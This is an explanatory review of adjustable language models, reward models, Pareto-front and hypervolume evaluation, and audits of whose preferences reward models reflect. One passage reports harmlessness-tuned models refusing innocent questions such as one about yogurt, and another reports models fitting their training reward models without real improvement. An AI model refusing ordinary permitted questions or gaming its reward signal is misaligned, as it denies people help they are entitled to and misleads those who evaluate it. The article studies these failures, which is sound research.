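# Testing whether interpolated and preference-conditioned language models serve real groups of people

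## Adjustable models, and what it would mean for one to serve a group

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. After the initial, largest stage of training, developers shape the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers or on judgments of which answers are better. This usually produces one model that behaves the same way for everyone. An adjustable model has a setting that an operator or user can change after training, such as how much weight to give caution relative to helpfulness.

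Researchers build such models because people disagree about what makes an answer good. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, begin by observing that helpfulness, harmlessness and humour conflict, and that different users want different trade-offs among them. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, describe the hope that each stakeholder can pick the compromise their situation calls for from a family of models covering a range of trade-offs. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, thought such tailoring could be especially useful to under-represented groups.

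These claims are about people, but the evidence for them is usually scores that other models compute. An objective is a quality, such as helpfulness, that developers train or score a model on. Trade-off weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each objective counts.

### Reward models and preference training

Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody has a formula for a helpful one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT, builds on such comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model to produce responses that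 the reward model scores highly. The reward model is normally a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number.

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard piece of statistics for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to choices. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

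where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the collected comparisons. A two-point lead for the response that the person chose costs only 0.13 on this measure, while a two-point deficit costs 2.13, so training pushes the scores towards the order that people gave.

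Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so only differences between scores matter, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. One point from a helpfulness reward model and one point from a harmlessness reward model each correspond to a certain change in the odds of a choice, but the formula doesn't specify how much of one quality a given person would give up for the other.

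The formula also pools everyone's judgements. Suppose that 100 people compare the same two responses and 70 choose the first. The best-fitting lead is ln(70/30), about 0.85 points. The lead is the same whether all 100 people lean slightly towards the first response, or 70 younger people firmly prefer it and 30 older people firmly prefer the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formula assumes there are no such annotator effects, that preferences are transitive, and that a single number captures everything people care about. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Lambert, however, calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. A developer who optimises or evaluates a model with these scores is using a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people themselves would judge.

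### Interpolated models and conditioned models

Given one reward model per objective, the obvious way to reach a particular trade-off is to multiply each score by its trade-off weight, add up the results and train a language model on the sum. Each new trade-off requires another training run. Lee and colleagues used about 102 GPU hours to cover eleven settings between harmlessness and helpfulness this way, with a small model and only two objectives. Interpolation and conditioning are two ways to avoid a separate training run for each trade-off.

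An interpolated model is an average of several networks. Rame and colleagues take one pre-trained network, fine-tune a separate copy of it for each objective, and then average the parameters, the learned numbers inside the copies:

θ(λ) = Σ λᵢθᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

Here θᵢ stands for all the parameters of copy i, and λᵢ for its share in the mixture. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, each parameter in the new network is 0.8 times the corresponding parameter in the first copy plus 0.2 times that in the second. The user can choose the shares after the copies are trained, without further training.

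Averaging the parameters of two good networks could easily produce a bad one, because a network's output does not depend linearly on its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on an empirical regularity. When the copies start from the same pre-trained network, their parameters stay close enough together that the averaged network earns, on each reward, at least the corresponding average of what the copies earn, or Rₖ(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ). They call this a working hypothesis and support it with experiments on text, images and simulated walking, but it fails for networks trained from scratch.

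Even where the regularity holds, the averaged network was never trained for the trade-off its shares suggest. Tsoi and Dönmez compared merged models with models trained directly at five intermediate settings, using one score for helpfulness and one for harm. They detected no difference in five of the ten comparisons, but near the helpful end of the range, the merged model scored well below the directly trained one on helpfulness. The size of this gap is uncertain because they trained each model only once. Still, a user who asks for "90% helpful" cannot assume that a 90% share will deliver it.

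A conditioned model is a single network that takes the requested balance of objectives as part of its input. Lee and colleagues open the prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of the objectives and the user's question. During training they vary the percentages and reward each response with its scores on the objectives, weighted by those percentages, so the network learns to act on the numbers. They asked the trained model which animals a person can hunt for fun. At full helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk and others. At an even split, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. At full harmlessness, it declined to answer. Even on a pair of objectives it had not been trained for, the model covered four to five times the range that the original network covered with the same prompts.

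A developer can also condition a model on a group of people, by naming or describing them. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, a dataset of preferences built from a survey of values, include the simplest version as a baseline, the line "The user is from [Country]". A richer baseline gives the model the country's scores on nine cultural dimensions. (Their own method is different again: they fine-tune a separate model for each country.)

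*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes these two kinds of conditioning, which are easy to confuse. Trade-off weights set how much of each quality a model should supply, without identifying who wants it. When a model is given a country's name instead, it has to infer what people there want from its earlier training, and it may rely on a stereotype.

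The evidence is divided in the same way. Researchers who plot a Pareto front (the set of results in which no objective can rise without another falling) or report its hypervolume (how much of the space of scores those results dominate) are mostly varying trade-off weights. Those who test models against real groups mostly name or describe the group. A fine front for harmlessness and helpfulness is no reason to expect that "The user is from Brazil" will yield answers that suit Brazilians, and success with the country's name would not show that some blend of a helpful network and a harmless one could do as well. Connecting the two would require producing trade-off weights for Brazilians and showing that Brazilians like the resulting answers.

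### What serving a group could mean

A stakeholder group is a set of real people, identified by country, age, religion, politics or a similar trait, whom a model is meant to serve. "Serve" can mean several things. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a research programme for models that respect diverse values, defines three ways in which a model can be pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

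- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep the current access. Reasonable answers are those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind them, or with substantial support in the population.
- A steerably pluralistic model follows a stated perspective faithfully. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons from that priority. The perspective can be a culture, a school of thought or a single value.
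- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three options, so do the model's answers.

Any of these could be taken as serving a group. Covering the range of views protects a minority from being left out, but everyone gets the same answer, so it needs no adjustable model. Following a stated perspective is the most natural fit for a model with a setting, but a group rarely has a single perspective, and Sorensen and colleagues note that disagreement can remain after a model has conditioned on a population. A different answer also isn't necessarily a faithful one. Wu and Bodhwani require the change to bring the model closer to independent evidence about the group, not merely to move it away from its default.

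A model that matches how common each view is in a group suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. It is less useful to an individual, because a resident with a view held by 20% of the group would get an opinion they don't share four times out of five.

The choice of population matters as much as the choice of sense. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that 50% of the whole population prefers A, although its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

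A model can also serve a group in the plainer sense that its members prefer the outputs or benefit from them. None of the formal definitions guarantees this. Agarwal and colleagues asked 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of values commonly held in their country. That is a sensible question about representation, but a Brazilian who disagrees with the majority on family or religion can pick one response as typical and want the other. People can also prefer outputs that don't benefit them, and Rame and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a personalised model will reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see. Preference is much easier to test than benefit, which depends on what happens to people afterwards and can't be measured by a choice between two responses.

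### From a good plot to a served group

Suppose that a developer has an excellent Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness and concludes that the model can serve some group in the plain sense, that its members will prefer what they get. The conclusion needs four assumptions:

1. The score for each quality tracks people's own judgment of that quality.
2. What the group wants is a function of the measured qualities.
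3. Somebody can find the right trade-off weights for the group.
4. Members of the group then prefer the result.

Audits that compare reward models with people's answers, group by group, bear on the first assumption. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven openly available reward models with survey answers from American demographic groups. The models fitted some groups better than others, the order of the groups was broadly similar across models, and prompting the models with a target group did not correct the differences. Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with anyone's values. When Tsoi and Dönmez changed only how their models generated text, to suppress repetition, the scores for both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on one dataset. By comparison, training had raised scores by 0.07 to 0.08 on another dataset, for the pair of objectives where it worked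 best. They could not tell whether the answers had improved or the reward model simply gives repetitive text lower scores.

The second assumption is partly theoretical, and Rame and colleagues state it openly. They prove that if the interpolated models cover the Pareto front and the user's true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy rewards, then some mixture is optimal for that user. They concede that weighted sums cannot capture every kind of human preference. The assumption could fail in the hunting example. Someone who objects to hunting for sport might want a reply that argues against it, and no setting between a list of animals and a refusal provides one. Some philosophers hold that certain values cannot be traded off against each other at all, a view that Sorensen and colleagues recognise as incompatible with benchmarks of this type.

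The assumption gains support if a weighted sum of the scores predicts which responses members of a group picked. PRISM, a dataset that links people's profiles to their feedback on model responses, allows tests of this general kind. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) checks reward models against the choices of PRISM participants in seven countries, but it uses one overall score rather than a separate score for each quality.

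Even if a suitable mixture exists, someone still has to find it. Rame and colleagues propose using the user's own trade-off weights if they are known, or else trying several mixtures on sample inputs and keeping the one that scores highest on the user's reward. They tested this on image captions, using a weighted sum of two automatic measures of word overlap as the "user", so the right answer was known. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an early study of merging models for personal preferences, simulated users who each declared one of the eight combinations of three either-or preferences. A real group comes with no such declaration, and its members may disagree. To test the third assumption, researchers could fit trade-off weights to some members' choices and then predict the choices of others, or let members adjust the setting themselves and see where they leave it.

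Testing the last assumption requires showing members of the group the outputs and recording which they choose, without telling them which model wrote each one. The comparison should include the unadjusted model and a setting meant for another group. If Indian and Japanese evaluators both prefer the same setting, one better model would serve both groups. Tsoi and Dönmez's human-rated data make this a serious possibility. Ratings for helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in only 3% of pairs, and a single model could improve both, so users would not need a setting that trades one for the other. By contrast, ratings for helpfulness and brevity favoured different responses in 77% of pairs.

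Direct evidence of this sort can also make up for doubts about earlier steps. If members reliably choose the adjusted outputs over the alternatives, it hardly matters whether the reward model measured helpfulness well. A Pareto front cannot make up for a lack of direct evidence, because drawing one means taking the scores as given.

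## Evidence from reward-model scores: Pareto fronts and hypervolume

The usual evidence for an adjustable model comes from experiments in which people contribute only the judgments used to train the reward models. The rest is computation, but researchers still make several choices, some of which can change which model ranks first.

### From objectives to a front

An experiment that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026 shows the usual procedure. They call their way of training a conditioned model MAESTRO.

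1. They choose objectives and a reward model for each. Harmlessness and helpfulness each get a scorer built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Humour gets a classifier that favours brief, casual replies over long explanations.
2. They sweep the trade-off weights from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points, which makes eleven settings.
3. The model answers the same test prompts at every setting.
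4. The reward models score each answer on each objective, and the researchers average the scores over the prompts.
5. Each setting is now a point with one coordinate per objective. The researchers plot the points and compute summary numbers from them.

Averages hide variation between prompts. A setting with an average helpfulness of 0.6 may answer every prompt passably, or half of them very well and half badly. The average also depends on which prompts were tested, so a group that asks about other things could have a different plot.

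Write Jₖ(s) for the average score of setting s on objective k. Setting s dominates setting t when

Jₖ(s) ≥ Jₖ(t) for every k, and Jₖ(s) > Jₖ(t) for at least one k.

The point (0.75, 0.75) dominates (0.6, 0.6), but neither (0.9, 0.3) nor (0.75, 0.75) dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of points that no other point dominates. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, because better data or a better training method might beat every point on the plot. *Beyond Compromise* (2026), which presents another method for balancing objectives, therefore pools the results of all the methods it compares and treats the undominated ones as the front. "Pareto-optimal" then means only that no other result in the comparison dominates the point.

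Hypervolume turns the plot into one number. Take a set of results S and a reference point r that is worse than all of them on every objective:

HV(S, r) = volume of the union of the boxes that stretch from r to J(s), over all s in S.

With two objectives, the boxes are rectangles, and overlapping area counts only once. *UniARM* (2026) gives the common interpretation that hypervolume captures both the quality of the results and their coverage of different trade-offs. A higher hypervolume therefore doesn't show which of the two improved.

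Papers often report three other measures alongside hypervolume. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports all three for a conditioned model that receives its trade-off weights through a small set of added parameters instead of through the prompt.

- Inner product is the average of Σ wₖJₖ(w) over the tested trade-off weights w, where J(w) is what the model earns when asked for w. Higher is better.
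- Sparsity is the mean squared gap between neighbouring results, Σ‖J⁽ⁱ⁾ − J⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾‖² / (m(N − 1)) for N results and m objectives. Lower is better.
- Spacing is the standard deviation of each result's distance to its nearest neighbour. Lower means more even.

Only the inner product measures whether a setting has its stated effect. A model whose results are the same at every setting gets a perfect score of zero on both sparsity and spacing, so a poor front can have low values. In one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, Rewarded Soups, the interpolation method of Rame and colleagues, had much better sparsity (890 against 5,333) and spacing than the conditioned model, but a smaller hypervolume (519 against 840).

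### A worked example

Suppose that two models each have three settings: all weight on the first objective, an even split, and all weight on the second. Their average scores are

- model A: (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6), (0.3, 0.9)
- model B: (0.8, 0.2), (0.75, 0.75), (0.2, 0.8).

Model A is better at both ends and model B is better in the middle, so neither front lies wholly outside the other.

With (0, 0) as the reference point, A's first result covers 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The second adds 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.18, and the third adds 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.09, for a total of 0.54. The same steps for B give 0.16 + 0.4125 + 0.01 = 0.5825, so B has the larger hypervolume.

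If the reference point moves to (−1, −1) and the models stay the same, A's hypervolume becomes 3.34 and B's becomes 3.1825, so A now ranks higher. Lowering the reference point by c on both axes adds c² to each model's area, plus c times the sum of its best score on each axis. Those sums are 1.8 for A and 1.6 for B. A lower reference point therefore gives more weight to the extremes of each front relative to the middle. In this example, A overtakes B once c exceeds 0.2125.

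The inner products are 0.80 for A and 0.783 for B. If somebody reversed A's control, so that a request for the first objective produced (0.3, 0.9), A's inner product would fall to 0.40. Its hypervolume would not change, because hypervolume depends only on where the points lie, not on which request produced them.

### Reference points and scales

Published advice on choosing a reference point allows many different choices. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls for a carefully chosen lower bound on each objective. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), which combines several specialised networks, requires a point that every candidate dominates, and both (0, 0) and (−1, −1) meet that condition in the example. *APEX* (2026), on vision-language generation, uses three different configurations for different analyses and acknowledges that the choice affects how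 to interpret the result. To analyse progress during training, it takes the reference point from an early stage so that large initial gains don't inflate the figures.

Lee and colleagues set their reference point by taking the lowest score on each axis across all methods and settings, then subtracting 10% of the range. The rule is clear and treats the methods alike, but it makes each method's hypervolume depend on which others are in the comparison.

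The effect can be large enough to change a ranking. With only models A and B, the rule puts the reference point at (0.13, 0.13), and B has the larger hypervolume, 0.391 to A's 0.323. Suppose a third model, C, is added, and its only result is (−0.2, −0.2), which is worse than both A and B on every reward. The reference point drops to (−0.31, −0.31), and A now has the larger hypervolume, 1.194 to B's 1.175.

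This cannot happen when one front lies outside another along its whole length. If, for each result of the second model, the first model has a result that matches or beats it on every reward, the first model's hypervolume is at least as large from any reference point. A plot in which one curve encloses the other is therefore stronger evidence than a difference between two hypervolumes, which is least reliable when the curves cross.

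Hypervolume also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 5 multiplies a two-objective hypervolume by 25 and a three-objective one by 125, provided that the reference point is scaled too. Zhong and colleagues multiplied their reward models' outputs by 5 to match the scale of a publicly available scorer. Their hypervolumes range from 0.01 to 17,097 across experiments, and only comparisons within one experiment are meaningful. Even percentage gains don't carry over from one experiment to another. With the same starting language model and the same two objectives, their method's hypervolume was 77% above that of Rewarded Soups when the axes were reward-model scores, but only 1% above it when the training method was different and the axes were accuracy at ranking labelled answers.

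A large number of objectives also exaggerates differences in hypervolume. In a test with ten objectives, including humorous, philosophical and sycophantic, Zhong and colleagues report a hypervolume of 0.12 against 0.01 and describe it as an order-of-magnitude improvement. A ten-dimensional box becomes twelve times as large when each side grows by about 28%. A 28% gain on each of ten objectives would still be impressive, but it is smaller than "order of magnitude" suggests. The scores measure how well each model predicted text that another language model had written when told to respond in a humorous way, a philosophical way and so on, so they involved no human judgment.

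Multiplying every score on one objective by a positive constant cannot change a hypervolume ranking, again provided that the reference point is rescaled too. A nonlinear transformation can change the ranking, even if it preserves the order of results on each objective. If we take the square root of every coordinate in the example, A beats B by 0.791 to 0.775, measured from (0, 0).

Even stretching one objective's scale can change whether A or B is better for a person with fixed trade-off weights. For a person with weights of (0.9, 0.1), A's best setting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 on the original scales, and B's best is worth 0.75. If the second objective's scores are multiplied by nine and the weights stay the same, A's best is worth 1.08 and B's is worth 1.35. Lee and colleagues train their model on unscaled scores, so the scales of the scorers they happened to use partly determine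 what a request for "90% helpful" means.

### Putting people into the measure

Suppose the scales of the two scores are fixed, people judge outcomes by a weighted sum of the scores, and everyone gets the setting that suits them best. Suppose 80% of a population has weights of (0.9, 0.1) and the other 20% weighs both objectives equally. The first group gets 0.84 from A and 0.75 from B, as above. The second gets 0.60 from A and 0.75 from B. The population's average is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.792 for A and 0.75 for B.

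So A serves this population better on average, although B has the larger hypervolume from (0, 0). If fewer than 62.5% of people belonged to the first group, B would have the higher average. The minority would be better off with B.

This calculation is an instance of expected utility, a measure from multi-objective reinforcement learning, the older field that trains agents to pursue several goals at once. Zintgraf and colleagues proposed it in 2015. If P is a distribution over the users' utility functions u, the value of a set of results S is

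EU(S) = average over u drawn from P of [ max over s in S of u(J(s)) ].

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) recommends measures of this kind over hypervolume because hypervolume doesn't correspond to any real-world notion of value. Adding a result at an extreme can raise the hypervolume sharply even if no user wants that result, but adding a valuable result close to existing ones barely changes it.

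Their example is a simulated dam that has to meet demand for water without flooding the land upstream. At one point during training, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30%. The two measures rose together, which is reassuring for anyone who has only hypervolume figures, but the size of the rise in hypervolume was a poor guide to how much users had gained.

Model A's middle setting accounts for 0.09 of the model's 0.54 hypervolume, but nobody whose utility is a weighted sum of the two scores gains anything from it, because (0.6, 0.6) lies exactly on the straight line between the model's two extremes. A person who weighs both objectives equally, for example, gets 0.6 from all three settings. Whether the extra area is spurious depends on people's preferences. Someone who dislikes lopsided answers would choose the middle setting, and a weighted sum does not represent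 that preference. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem in training. Where a front bends inwards, maximising a weighted sum always leads to one of its ends, so the method selects training data along a direction in the space of scores instead.

Hypervolume can itself be written as an average over imaginary users. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, use an identity that, for m objectives and a reference point at zero, reads

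HV(S) ∝ average over directions w of [ max over s in S of minₖ (Jₖ(s)/wₖ)ᵐ ].

Each direction w can stand for a user who judges a result by its worst score relative to w. A user with w = (0.6, 0.8) rates each of A's three settings by the smaller of two ratios. These ratings are 0.375, 0.75 and 0.5 before raising to the power m, so the user picks the second setting. Using hypervolume therefore means assuming that users are spread evenly over all directions from the reference point and care only about their worst relative score. Moving the reference point changes these hypothetical users' preferences.

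Mukherjee and colleagues use hypervolume both to train models and to evaluate them. They jointly train five versions of a model, with a shared body and separate output layers, to cover as much volume as possible between them. This suits a developer who wants to offer varied options without knowing anyone's trade-off weights in advance. The training objective uses how likely each version is to produce highly rewarded example answers, and the final comparison again uses reward models. Their front dominated those of both rival methods in all three set-ups for harmlessness and humour, but in only one of three for harmlessness and helpfulness. The experiment didn't have people choose among the versions.

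Expected utility replaces the reference point with a distribution over people, which is an improvement because researchers can find out how people differ but not which reference point is correct. Hayes and colleagues warn, however, that the measure means little without a good distribution. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the usual practice, which is to use a weighted sum and spread the trade-off weights uniformly. For cases where nobody can defend any distribution, Hayes and colleagues offer maximal utility loss, the largest amount that any user loses by having this set of results instead of the best available set. This loss is 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B when the best available set is the pooled results of both models and a user's utility can be any weighted sum. A developer who worries most about the worst-served person would therefore pick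 B.

Definitions also differ on whether the user or the model has to find the right setting. The formula above gives each user the best result in the set. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead credits each user with the result the model produces for their stated weights, again using the inner product and a chosen distribution. If A's control were reversed, users who trusted its labels would get much worse results, even though they could still find the best one by trying every setting.

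When scores are noisy, the setting that looks best for a user is often one that scored well by chance on the test prompts. Hayes and colleagues advise evaluating the candidate settings again, separately and thoroughly, before anyone chooses among them.

### Rewarded Soups and its uniform users

Rame and colleagues applied many of these methods to interpolated language models in 2023. Their text experiments used LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and covered summarizing news and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a general assistant. Most tasks had two reward models. The researchers plotted the scores of models blended in varying proportions.

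In each case the curve bulged above the straight line between the two specialised copies, as their working hypothesis predicts. It also passed through the result of training a network directly on the average of both rewards. For the two summarisation tasks, they also plotted the full front of directly trained networks. They measured hypervolume as the area between the curve and an ideal point, so lower is better, the reverse of the usual convention. Interpolation used two training runs and came close to direct training, which used many. It scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news, about 8% worse, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit, about 1% better.

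For the summaries, one axis was a reward model focused on completeness and the other was one focused on factual accuracy. Those are different qualities, but it is hard to think of a group that wants less accurate news summaries. For the remaining text tasks, all the reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, and they differed only in architecture and training. A front between two of these models trades off two measurements of the same quality, so there is no reason to think its ends would suit different communities.

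Rame and colleagues also computed an expected utility. They assigned each user a reward of (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂, with μ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, gave each user the best of eleven mixtures, and averaged the resulting rewards. They found that matching this average took far more than two separately trained networks. This is a sensible way to measure efficiency, but reading the average as the benefit to a population assumes that users who care only about R₁ are as common as those who want an even balance, and no survey or record of choices supports that assumption.

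In the worked example, A and B would nearly tie for users with uniformly distributed weights, with averages of 0.750 and 0.754, whereas the 80/20 population clearly preferred A. The uniform distribution also depends on how the objectives are scaled, so it is not a neutral choice when there is no data. If the second objective's scores are multiplied by nine and the weights are again drawn uniformly, half of the users give the first objective less than a tenth of the weight, measured on the original scale.

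### MAESTRO and the check with other scorers

A conditioned model trained on average performance may neglect a range of trade-off weights that is hard to serve and rarely comes up in training, and uniform averages can hide this. In MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues therefore add an adversary, a procedure that keeps shifting training towards the weights the model currently serves worst.

The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B, the successor to the model in the 2023 study, on three datasets. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails contain requests to an assistant, many of them harmful in BeaverTails, and the third contains Reddit posts to summarise. They compared their method with networks trained directly for each setting; Rewarded Soups; Bone Soups, a variant of Rewarded Soups whose component models are trained on skewed mixtures of rewards; Panacea; and Rewards-in-Context, a conditioned model that is given target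 scores in its prompt. The table gives averages over five training runs for the methods compared numerically.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful (BeaverTails) | Hypervolume, humour–helpful (BeaverTails) | Hypervolume, summary–faithful | Inner product, summary–faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.65 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
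| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.60 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's lead is large compared with the variation between runs, and its curve is the outermost in the plots for harmlessness and helpfulness. Its weighted score in its worst-served setting was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the next best method, Bone Soups. This result is the most relevant to minorities if they are people with unusual trade-off weights.

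The summarisation results are less clear. MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups in hypervolume is well within the variation between runs. Panacea has the smallest hypervolume but the highest inner product, so whether it looks worst or best depends on which metric is used.

Lee and colleagues traced part of this to the reward models. They took answers from a model trained for neither objective and checked how often two reward models agreed on which of two answers was better. The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed 26% of the time, so raising one score usually meant lowering the other. The summary quality and faithfulness models agreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, which left little trade-off to adjust. When they replaced the summary reward model with another one, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every setting. An adjustable model therefore needs reward models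 that disagree systematically, but that disagreement doesn't show whether members of any group feel the same conflict.

A model can also learn to score well on a particular reward model without improving at the quality that reward model is meant to measure. To test for this, Lee and colleagues rescored every method's existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still performed best on both assistant datasets. Rewards-in-Context, which had trained well against the original reward models, fell far behind the methods based on reinforcement learning. The check therefore distinguished a method that had fitted its original reward models from methods whose gains carried over to new ones.

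It also exposed a fault in one of the original scorers. On HH-RLHF, models set mostly to harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training scored these refusals high but the new one scored them low, so the harmless half of every method's front got worse on both axes. Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test, because refusal is the right response to its harmful prompts.

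On the original plot, the harmless end looked like an attractive option for a cautious group, such as parents of young children, but a model there would have refused to discuss yogurt with them. The second set of scorers revealed this fault because it didn't favour needless refusals. If both sets had favoured them, the fronts would have matched without reflecting what people want.

### What the scores can establish

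Pareto fronts are good evidence that a model is controllable. When its scores move steadily in the requested direction as the trade-off weights change, and the inner product is high, the setting has a real effect that roughly matches its label, at least as measured by the reward models. A developer needs to know this before testing the model on people, because a setting with no effect cannot make the model serve different groups differently.

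Reward-model scores are also good evidence of efficiency. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO for harmlessness and helpfulness in about 9 GPU hours. Rewarded Soups took 18.5, and separate networks for the eleven settings took more than ten times as many hours as MAESTRO, yet MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded theirs. Zhong and colleagues also obtained a better front from one model than from eleven trained separately. Each study compared its methods on the same prompts with the same scorers, so the comparisons are fair in those respects.

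Zhong and colleagues go further and conclude that a single model can align with any human preferences. They acknowledge, however, that it is unclear how to find the trade-off weights that suit a given user, and they suggest that users could try several settings and decide for themselves. Their scores support the claim that one model can produce a compromise with little compute, once somebody has specified the compromise and accepted the reward models used to score it.

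## Audits of the reward models: whose preferences they score

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of labelled pairs. Elle notes that leading models score above 95% on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of this kind. But every pair there has one correct answer, so the accuracy doesn't show whose judgment the model matches when people disagree. To find out, researchers use reward models to score answers to contested questions, then compare the scores with the views of identified groups.

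### From scores to opinions

Elle turned scores into something comparable with a survey. Each of seven reward models scored every answer option for a question, and a softmax converted the scores into shares:

D(c | q) = exp(r(q, c)) / Σ exp(r(q, c′)), summed over all options c′.

Options that score 2, 1 and 0 receive shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. For a group of people, the matching distribution is the share of members who picked each option. The alignment between the two is

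A = average over questions of [1 − (distance between the distributions) / (largest possible distance)],

so 1 is a perfect match. Where the options form a scale, Elle measured distance by how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The questions came from PRISM and from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, which supplied 493 questions and separate results for 60 groups.

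The overall level of alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. Across all PRISM respondents, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the model. The order of the groups was more stable. On the Pew questions, the models aligned most closely with people from the American South with less formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. The rank correlation between models, which is 1 when two models rank the groups in the same order, averaged 0.67. It was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.30 among ethnic groups. On PRISM it was lower, from 0.08 to 0.66 depending on the trait.

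Part of this pattern could come from converting scores into distributions. Suppose one group splits 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% over a question's four ordered options, and another splits 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. A reward model ranks the options in the order listed but gives them almost equal scores. Its distribution is nearly flat, so its alignment is about 0.95 with the first group and 0.65 with the second. Multiplying the scores by a large number gives the first option almost the whole distribution, and the alignments become about 0.55 and 0.85. The nearest group changes from the first to the second, even though the model ranks the options in the same order.

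Flat scores would also explain why people at the political extremes ranked low, if their answers are more concentrated than other people's. The seven models agree, which makes it less likely that the ranking is purely an artefact of flat scores, unless most of the models give nearly flat scores. Comparing the models with a scorer that rates every option equally would show whether the ranking is such an artefact.

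A reward model can also harm a group without misrepresenting its opinions. One question in BBQ, a question set designed to expose stereotypes, describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Without more information, the right reply is that nobody can tell. One of the seven models, Beaver, never gave that type of reply the highest score, whereas the smaller of two Pythia models tended to. Training a language model on Beaver's scores could therefore make it less likely to reply that the answer is unknown. All seven models are old, and Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so the exact order of the groups may not hold for current reward models.

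### What the base model contributes

A reward model starts as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated how much of that original model remains after training. For a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they can score every token in the vocabulary (the words and word fragments from which a model builds text) as a reply, so they are certain to find the highest-scoring one-token reply. Several of the same researchers had earlier examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one based on Gemma, Google's family of open models, gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one based on Llama, Meta's family, gave them to variants of "Freedom".

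The team then ran a broader test on ten high-ranking reward models, using 54 versions of the question. Scoring whole vocabularies that many times would have taken a lot of compute, so they scored lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (success, skills, capability) and communion (love, friends, relationships). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d of about 0.4) and only relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words in the top ten for both families, by 5 to 0 for Gemma and by 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama.

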